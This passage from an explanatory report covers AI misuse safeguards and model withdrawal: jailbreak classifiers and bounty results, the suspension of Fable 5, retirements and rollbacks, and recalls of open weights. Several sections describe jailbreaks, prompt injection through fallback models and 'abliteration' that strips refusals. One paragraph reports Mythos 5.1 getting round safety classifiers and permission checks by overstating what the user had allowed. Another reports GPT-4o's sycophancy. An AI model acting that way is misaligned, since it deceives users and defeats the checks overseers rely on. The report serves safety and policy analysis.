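The clearest gain is in cost. If the oldest design adds about a quarter to the cost of running a model, then the newest adds less than 1%. The refusal rate also fell, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the newest design explains little of that drop, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the oldest design already had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

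The evidence of greater security is weaker. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found no universal jailbreak of the final system and one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. If the final system had been no more secure than the oldest, the same number of attempts would have exposed about 3.7 such weaknesses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Bounty programmes can also miss jailbreaks. Experts outside the programme found universal ones for the design with two classifiers, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

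A successful jailbreak may also make the model less useful to the attacker. When the researchers applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. They expect attackers to find versions that reduce its performance less.

### Retraining a guard on a few attacks

No guard has stopped every attack, so developers also need to respond quickly when one gets through. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how few examples of a new jailbreak a guard needs to block similar ones. They tried six known types of attack on three models, using Llama Guard 2, an open-weight classifier from Meta, to check the input.

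For each type of attack, a language model made 1,000 attempts to adapt the observed example to other harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned the guard on these variations and on harmless requests, and set its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged. After one example of each type, the attacks' average success rate fell by a factor of more than 240, or more than 15 for altered versions that the guard had not seen. Text-matching rules written by a language model also worked well on the original attacks but much less well on the altered ones.

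This suits a developer like Alder, which has a handful of prompts from a researcher's report and wants a fix before it has time to retrain the model. But someone has to notice the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assume that the provider can recognise harmful answers after sending them, which is too late if a single answer can cause serious harm.

### How Anthropic changed the guards on Claude Fable 5

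Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with guards covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. Flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic told users when this happened. It said that fewer than 5% of sessions were affected. Outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test.

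Another guard, which covered requests about developing frontier language models, was not visible to users at first. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made the wrong trade-off and would make the guard visible. It warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

Within days of Fable 5's launch, Amazon researchers reported a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The report led to government restrictions and a temporary suspension of the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the fix, a new classifier that the company trained in under three weeks. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't cover other techniques. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though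 Anthropic doesn't say how many more.

Many of these false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests it believes are probably harmless, as a safety margin. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers then usually reaches only requests in the margin. Anthropic believes this is all the Amazon technique did, since several weaker models could produce the same results.

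The margin was widest in biology, where the launch version blocked almost everything. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower guard. Staff had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then used the new version to produce training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology questions went to the fallback model about 85% less often. Users could now ask about lab results or symptoms, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests but doesn't report how often it misses them.

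Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model's guard lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly helps defenders, but still blocks the same search in compiled programs, which attackers more often need. The guard flags harmless work less often than Fable 5's did at launch, but more often than Opus 5's. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), by the software blogger paddo, cites Anthropic's figures that programmers using Claude Code, the company's coding tool, should see about 60% fewer interruptions per session.

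The looser guard held up well in outside tests. One firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and 6,500 requests on it without getting a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. The testers got one in four sessions, but a second, weaker model had supplied the critical steps, and Anthropic's guard cannot monitor what users do with other companies' models.

### The price of a fallback

During tests of hacking ability, the guard on Fable 5.1 sent requests to Opus 4.8 so consistently that Fable did about as well as Opus. This is intended, but the guard also intervenes in other work. Fable 5.1 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offers only to vetted users, but the two have different guards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of technical tasks that includes physics simulation and formal proofs, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%. As paddo points out, the test contains no cybersecurity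 tasks. Anthropic attributes the gap to an earlier, less precise version of the cybersecurity guard.

Outside testers saw a similar effect with Fable 5, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. On a test called Agents' Last Exam, the model passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, but the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the guard diverted responses to Opus 4.8. The overall rate of 22.0% implies that the guard intervened in about 15% of tasks. The diverted tasks may also have been harder, which could explain part of the difference.

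A fallback can be less safe in some respects than the model it replaces. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, with its guards on, against prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in a document or web page that an agent reads. In one test, the guard sent 64% of requests to a fallback. Every successful attack came through the fallback, and none through the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In a test of agents operating a computer, 21 of 29 successful attacks involved a fallback. These figures come from the system card as quoted by paddo, who argues that the guard sends the riskiest requests to the model with the weaker defences. Because the two models received different requests, the figures don't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled the requests sent to the fallback. A developer that adds a fallback to Alder should still test the whole service, including the older model.

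### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

After the Amazon report, Anthropic said that the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft that Anthropic published covers cybersecurity and rates each jailbreak on four points:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
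- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn of the technique.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level should be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level if the scores understate the danger, for example when no quick fix exists, but may not lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain is always CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

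The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it then would have been rated serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. The rating therefore depends on what other tools can do as well as on the guarded model.

Anthropic says other models could match the results of the Amazon technique, so the technique would score at or near zero for capability gain. Yet the US government had found the report serious enough to restrict the model. A shared scale could help settle such disagreements, but companies that would be judged on this scale are also drafting it, and the score for capability gain depends on which other models the assessors choose for comparison.

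### Flaws that a guard may not recognise

The guards described so far look for restricted subjects. Flaws that don't involve a particular subject are harder to describe in a constitution. If Alder flatters its users, each sentence may look friendly and harmless, and if a backdoor makes it write subtly faulty code, the code may look ordinary. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers could write constitutions for misaligned behaviour too, but they tested the method only on weapons.

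A model that works as an agent may also interfere with its own guards. While monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed. These and a few related cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own.

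For milder problems, a provider can start every conversation with standing instructions. Without them, and without the production guards, Fable 5.1 gave an acceptable response to 94.67% of harmful test requests. With the instructions used on Claude.ai, that rose to 99.53%, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 0.34%. Companies that use the model through the API have to write their own instructions.

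### Who runs the guard on a downloaded model?

A company that hosts a model itself also has to supply the guard, and it can use an open guard model to do so. Llama Guard, which Meta first released in 2023, labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard checks text against a written policy supplied with it, so an operator can change the rules without training. Neither is tied to one model. Peng and colleagues put Llama Guard 2 in front of models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, and they say such input guards match systems already in use. Download counts would not show how many self-hosted models have a guard, because a downloaded guard may go unused and one copy may serve many models.

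The insurance firm that runs its own Alder has good reasons to install a guard. It can choose a threshold that suits its work, and it will need to, because claims files are full of injuries, overdoses and fires that a general guard might flag. A guard with 8 billion parameters adds little computing to a model ten times larger, but it could come close to doubling the computing for a model of its own size. A probe would need much less computing, but the firm would have to train one on its own version of Alder or get one from the developer.

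Keeping the guard current is harder. If the firm handles 5,000 requests a day and one in 100,000 is harmful, it will see a harmful request about once every 20 days, too rarely to learn about new attacks from its own logs. It would depend on the developer or a shared reporting scheme for examples and updated guards, and it would have to install the updates.

Alder answers in the same way whether or not a guard checks the result, so a hostile user who has the weights can leave the guard out. Anthropic's tests give an idea of how much a guard can hold back. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on an older version of the Firefox browser. Fable 5.1 has the same weights, so anyone who obtained a copy of them would get that ability without the guard.

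## Can access to a hosted model be withdrawn?

A provider can withdraw a hosted model from all users within hours, usually sooner than it could train and test a fix. It can also shut down versions that customers have fine-tuned on its servers, which may not change when the provider updates the original model. But withdrawal cuts off harmless users along with harmful ones, and it does little to stop attackers who can switch to a similar model.

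### Four ways to take a model away

Suppose Alder's developer discovers that its latest update made the hosted model more likely to help people break into computers. The developer can roll back, which means replacing the current version with an earlier one that is ready to run and whose behaviour is familiar. But a rollback removes only the faults that the update introduced, so it can't fix a fault that every version of Alder has had.

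The developer could instead restrict the model, for example by switching off Alder's tool for running code or by offering security work only to vetted organisations. This does less damage than a shutdown, but the developer has to recognise the requests or people it wants to exclude, which is easy with a short list of customers. In spring 2026, the US government asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications company from Mythos, its model for vetted users. Anthropic did so quickly, according to a source in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

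A suspension temporarily stops all use of the model. Retirement is meant to be permanent, and providers normally announce it weeks or months ahead.

These measures affect apps in different ways. An app usually specifies a model in each request. After a rollback, the app keeps working, though it may behave differently. After a suspension or retirement, its requests fail unless its maker has arranged for another model to take over. Some apps specify a dated version, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20. Neither a bad update nor its reversal should affect these apps, because the dated version stays the same.

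### Five days with a flattering model

OpenAI's rollback of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows how quickly a provider can act once it decides to. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. Late that night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers were trying to avoid new faults.

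Most of the delay came before OpenAI decided to withdraw the update. The update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in advance liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It now thinks that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

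ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the update reached a great many people in just a few days. The rollback left them with a working chatbot and removed only a few days' worth of changes.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. At the same time, it released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer guards, to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

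Herrera and Nolan report that on Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, first told White House officials and then told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a way his researchers had found to bypass Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

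Accounts of Friday differ. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or take the model down, and that Amodei refused (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). An official told Axios that the government had spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company. A source at Anthropic said that officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

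At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a written order requiring it to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. They were offline by about 10 p.m.

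GitHub removed Fable from every version of Copilot, its coding assistant, on the day the model was suspended (GitHub, 2026). Users could still choose other Claude models because the order covered only the two new ones.

### Was the finding serious enough?

The government was worried about who might get the model's hacking abilities. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats, because none surpassed the level set by Mythos. Fable had the same underlying model as Mythos, so officials seem to have seen any weakness in its safeguards as a possible way to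 get the hacking abilities.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the weakness was small. It said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic argued that if models used by hundreds of millions of people were withdrawn over such findings as a general standard, almost all new releases would halt. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

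Anthropic's later tests on other models supported its narrower claim. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic also found that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

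These results show that the reported technique gave attackers almost nothing new. They do not rule out a broader jailbreak that nobody had found, and Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find one. The disagreement was therefore partly about whether a government should wait for evidence of such a jailbreak before acting.

The order's legal basis was also disputed. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground" and relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems, especially those that people use only through an API. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

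### A return in stages

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 US institutions. Anthropic did not have to check each user's nationality, because it only had to know which organisation it was serving.

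The public had used Fable for about three days before losing access for more than 18 days. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the reported technique. Access returned on 1 July through Anthropic's own services, but customers who used Fable through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry waited longer.

The return was conditional on Anthropic agreeing to look for security risks in the models and to tell the government about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

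Customers could do little to prepare for a withdrawal that came without notice. The law firm Steptoe concluded in *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* that nothing critical should depend on a single model. An app's maker can follow that advice by keeping a second model ready, but then has to test both for safety.

### Planned retirement, resellers and fine-tuned versions

Providers routinely retire models, mostly to free computing capacity or because few people still use them. The notice periods below come from OpenAI's deprecation policy, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and AWS's *Model lifecycle*. The AWS terms apply to models added to Bedrock on or after 7 September 2026.

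| Provider | Minimum notice | After the end date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for general models, 3 for specialised variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews | Standard access ends, but some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Requests fail, but Anthropic keeps the weights |
| Amazon Bedrock | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | Requests fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the model's provider |

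OpenAI can shorten the notice it gives before retiring a model when safety or compliance requires it. Without such an exception, a retirement policy would be too slow for an emergency.

A developer's retirement date does not always apply to resellers. Bedrock sets its own dates for Claude models, and Google does the same for the versions it manages. Anthropic retired Claude Haiku 3 from its own services on 20 April 2026, but Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations* gives a shutdown date of 23 August. If Alder's developer retired a flawed version only from its own services, people could keep using it through a reseller. A contract can prevent this. On Bedrock, OpenAI's own retirement terms apply to GPT-6.1 Sol, including the exception for safety.

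Fine-tuned versions on a provider's servers are the easiest descendants of a model to withdraw, because the provider holds every copy. OpenAI shuts down its customers' fine-tuned versions on the same day as the model they came from. During Bedrock's notice period, customers can keep using versions they have already fine-tuned, but cannot start new fine-tuning on the old model. In mid-2025, Microsoft's Azure service retired fine-tuned models and their base models on separate schedules. A provider with separate schedules needs to check for fine-tuned versions that could stay available after a flawed original is retired.

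A rollback doesn't change customers' fine-tuned versions in the same way. If a customer fine-tuned Alder in March and the developer later rolls back an April update, the customer's version keeps its March weights. To remove a flaw from that version, the provider has to change it separately or shut it down.

Shutting down a fine-tuned model hurts the customer more than shutting down an ordinary one, because the customer paid for the fine-tuning and cannot take the weights elsewhere. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a forum discussion, one developer asked whether the money spent on fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted when OpenAI retired the model. OpenAI will retire it on 14 January 2027. Existing customers lose the ability to start new self-serve fine-tuning jobs on 6 January, so they can't train a replacement that way afterwards.

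### When users want the old model back

OpenAI found it much harder to retire GPT-4o than to roll back its update. The company removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but restored it for paying subscribers after they protested. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some had become attached to it. Others told OpenAI they needed more time to move their work, or that they preferred the model's warmth.

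OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day by then. Of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, 0.1% would be 500,000. The company had also given its newer models more of the personality that users missed.

OpenAI then moved users at different times. Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions, switched automatically to newer models. Business and education customers could keep GPT-4o in their custom GPTs until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers can still use two versions from 2024 through the API until 14 January 2027. OpenAI announced that date only three months ahead, although its current policy promises at least six months' notice for generally available models. It didn't explain the difference.

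GPT-4o was known for being too eager to please, and some users wanted it back after OpenAI retired it because they liked its warmth. OpenAI did not present the retirement as a safety measure, but a provider that withdraws a model for safety reasons can expect similar pressure to reverse the decision if the model's flaw is close to a quality that users like.

### How much risk does a withdrawal remove?

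A withdrawal prevents only the harm that attackers cannot cause with something else. For a rough estimate, let H be the harm per month that attackers would cause with the withdrawn model, S the harm they would cause with the best substitute, and T the number of months before a substitute catches up:

harm prevented ≈ (H − S) × T

Suppose attackers would use Alder to break into 50 networks a month and could break into 40 with another model. Withdrawing Alder prevents ten break-ins a month, not 50. If an equally capable open-weight model appears after five months, withdrawal will have prevented about 50 break-ins in total. Withdrawal could even increase break-ins if attackers move from a service with logs and safeguards to a private copy that nobody monitors.

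One possible substitute for Fable arrived four days after the suspension. On 16 June, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested its hacking abilities on two benchmarks. ExploitBench uses 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, part of the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets towards a full exploit for each. CTF-Archive consists of 285 difficult hacking puzzles. These are the results in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026):

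| Model | Who could use it | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone, with the weights | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The public, through a provider | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | The public, through a provider | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI turned off the safeguards around the three hosted models for these tests, so the public versions would probably help an attacker less than the versions tested. It did not need to do this for GLM-5.2, which refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing exploits. Anyone who runs GLM-5.2 can also remove its refusals.

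Two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, rated GLM-5.2 more highly, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). They judged it about equal to leading US models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. The ratings may differ because the tasks differed, since turning a vulnerability into a full exploit is often harder than finding it.

Attackers could already do the work in Amazon's report with substitutes for Fable, so suspending it removed almost no risk from that work. But nothing openly available matched Mythos Preview at developing exploits. If attackers had found a way to get abilities of that level from Fable, the suspension could have prevented serious harm, but nobody had shown such a way.

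Such an advantage over open models may last only months. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The estimate is based on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the closed model Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. A full attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude model.

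AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has run fewer tests of that kind. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. AISI's estimate compares GLM-5.2 with models released up to February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came later and were unusually large advances, and AISI warns that open models may not repeat those advances on the same schedule.

The lag also gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. A suspension uses up some of that time. Fable was unavailable for roughly a tenth of a four-to-seven-month lag, and security teams that relied on it had to use something else. The loss was smaller for Glasswing partners, since about 200 organisations kept access to an earlier Mythos model, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

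Stronger substitutes soon followed. Kimi K3, whose developer had promised to publish the weights at the end of July, scored 32% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). During those two weeks, the company could still have decided not to release them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them.

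## Can a model that has already been downloaded be recalled?

A developer can stop distributing a model's weights, but it cannot take back or disable copies that other people hold. Taking down the official page mainly affects people who have not yet downloaded the model and people whose software fetches it by name. Hosting platforms can make the remaining copies harder to find, and regulators can demand that a provider attempt a recall. But when developers have withdrawn open weights, the models have stayed in circulation.

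### What happens when the page closes

Suppose Alder's developer deletes the model's page on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open weights. The site hosts more than 2 million models, with 1.7 billion downloads in total, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025). People who visit Alder's page get an error, and so does any program that downloads Alder by name when someone installs the program on a new machine. Alder still works on machines that already have its files, because a model can run without contacting the page it came from.

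Some users will have uploaded the files elsewhere. A platform can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. But changing a single weight changes the hash, and many of the copies in circulation have been altered. People often compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, so that it fits on cheaper hardware. If Alder has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, its files take up 140 GB, and a 4-bit version takes up about 35 GB. The compressed model behaves much like the original, but its files have different hashes, as do those of fine-tuned and merged versions.

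### Three withdrawals

Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, a language model, in April 2024 and deleted it within hours. In an apology on X quoted by Android Authority, the team said they had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a check for harmful or offensive output. Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication, according to a news report summarised on Slashdot. Microsoft therefore withdrew the model because its researchers had missed a step, not because anyone had found a particular flaw.

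By then several people had downloaded the files, and they reuploaded them to GitHub and Hugging Face, 404 Media reported. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, was already offering WizardLM-2. It listed the model as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", after the Mixtral model that Microsoft's researchers had started from, so a search for "WizardLM" could have missed it. OctoAI kept its copy and published its own toxicity tests.

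About ten days after the release, the GitHub user ethanc8 (2024) listed places where people could still get the team's models in *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models*. The list came with a warning that ethanc8 had not verified that the copies matched the originals. Deleting a model that people still want can push them toward strangers' files, which may contain a backdoor. A developer can reduce that risk by publishing the hashes of the original files when it takes them down.

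Runway created the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 with funding from Stability AI, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). The model was withdrawn after Stanford researchers reported in December 2023 that LAION-5B, a collection of more than 5 billion captioned images used to train such models, contained images of child sexual abuse. One of the researchers, David Thiel, said that legitimate platforms could stop offering the older Stable Diffusion for download (Fortune, 2023).

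Runway removed the model from Hugging Face eight months later, in late August 2024. It called this a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Until then the model had been easily accessible, although the Stanford researchers had identified it as the most popular one for generating explicit images.

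The removal did inconvenience ordinary users. muhammad-mujtaba-ai posted *"runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" taken down* on the page of another model that relied on Stable Diffusion 1.5, telling others that the official address no longer worked and that they should use something else. But an unaffiliated account soon put a mirror on Hugging Face itself, and programmers could switch to it by changing one line of code. Thousands of fine-tuned versions also remained on various sites.

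Google's removal of Gemma, a family of open-weight models, was narrower. In late 2025, Google took Gemma out of AI Studio, its website for developers, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Google said in a post on X that it had never meant for consumers to ask Gemma factual questions, and that developers could still use it through the API.

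Anyone could still download the weights. Google's step made sense if the main danger was that the public would take Gemma's answers as fact, since few people would install a model themselves. But every copy of Gemma still tended to make up accusations.

### Platforms as a point of control

Most people look for open models in a few places, so a platform can limit a model's spread more effectively than its developer can. When users flag a model as high-risk, Hugging Face says it considers showing the model less prominently, asking the owner to make it private, requiring people to request access, or disabling it.

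A model removed from one platform may reappear on another. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for image models, changed its rules and deleted at least 50,000 models designed to imitate real people. Users had archived many of them, and 404 Media found that more than 5,000 were back on Hugging Face by July. That is roughly a tenth of the total, so the deletion probably made most of these models harder to find. Its effect also depended on whether Hugging Face would remove them too, and the company did not answer 404 Media's questions about this.

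Hugging Face's written rules are fairly strict. According to *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, ConductAtlas' archive of the policy, they restrict content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. Penalties go as far as closing an account. The company also reserves the right to moderate other machine-learning content as the technology advances, but ConductAtlas notes that the policy gives no criteria for this and doesn't promise notice.

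Enforcement has been uneven. In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). One of the tags, "abliterated", refers to a technique that finds the internal pattern behind a model's refusals and removes it from the weights. The count leaves out models whose uploaders didn't label them, and it may include duplicates or compressed versions of the same model.

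In early October, Hugging Face took down a descendant of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's open-weight model, that its creator had advertised for offensive hacking. In November the same creator still offered another stripped version of GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting conditions. The creator said this version refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. A different account offered a GLM-5.3 descendant that it said was built for offensive hacking and had produced working ransomware. Hugging Face did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed one such model and left the others.

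Part of the difficulty is the word "designed". A model without refusals will help criminals, but also security testers whose legitimate requests the original model kept refusing. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research abliteration builds on, said he was torn about whether platforms should host abliterated models.

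Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but argues that offering everyone a model with them already removed is still different. How much a takedown achieves depends on how hard it is to make a replacement. Tools such as Weidmann's have made this easy for small models. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, which would take up about 375 GB even at 4 bits each, so altering or running it requires expensive hardware. Someone without such hardware would have to rent it or pay a company that already hosts the model. These companies can refuse to serve a stripped version and can see who is using it.

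### What regulators can order

European law already provides for recalls of AI models. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*). Before the Commission makes such a request, its AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. The Act uses the term "systemic risk" for possible large-scale harm from the most capable models. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

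Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that fails to comply with such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, meaning products built on models, but the same distinction presumably applies to models. Withdrawal is any measure aimed at preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall is any measure aimed at getting a system back from professional users, taking it out of service or disabling it. Because both definitions refer to a measure's aim, a provider might comply by making a serious attempt, even if thousands of copies survive, but Article 93 does not say how much effort is enough.

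The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to destroy models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete face-recognition models built with users' photos, after alleging that the company had misled those users. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data its app had collected from children without their parents' consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a broader order that required it to delete the images its face-recognition system had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

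These orders punished companies for how they obtained or used people's data. A model that helps burglars or hackers but was trained on lawfully obtained text would not obviously fall under them. The companies also hadn't published weights for anyone to download, so they could delete their own copies and write to a limited number of business partners.

### What a provider could do to comply

If the Commission asked Alder's developer to recall the model a year after release, the developer could take down its own page in minutes, but the rest of the recall would depend on other people.

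| Copy of Alder | Who can stop it | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Official download | The developer | Nothing more |
| Exact mirror on a platform | The platform | The hashes of the original files |
| Compressed or fine-tuned version on a platform | The platform | A search of names and descriptions, or tests of how suspected copies behave |
| Copy that a hosting company runs for customers | The hosting company | A list of companies offering the model |
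| Private copy | Whoever holds it | The holder's identity and consent |

A recall fails at the last row. If the developer had required people to register before downloading, it could at least write to them. The insurance firm would probably reply, especially if its lawyers thought keeping the model might make the firm liable for damage. But a hostile user would have registered under a false name or downloaded the files from a mirror.

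A licence can give a developer the right to restrict a downloaded model without giving it the technical means. The licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5 reserves the right to restrict prohibited uses "remotely or otherwise", but the model's files contain nothing that would let anyone do so. Many developers instead publish weights under the MIT or Apache licence. The Apache licence states that its copyright permission is irrevocable, so a developer that used it could not simply withdraw that permission, even from law-abiding users.

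For these reasons, a recall order would work best soon after release, before many people have made copies, and against models so large that most people use them through a hosting company. That period can be as short as a few hours, which was enough time for people to copy WizardLM-2 and for at least one company to start serving it.

### Eleven days with GLM-5.3

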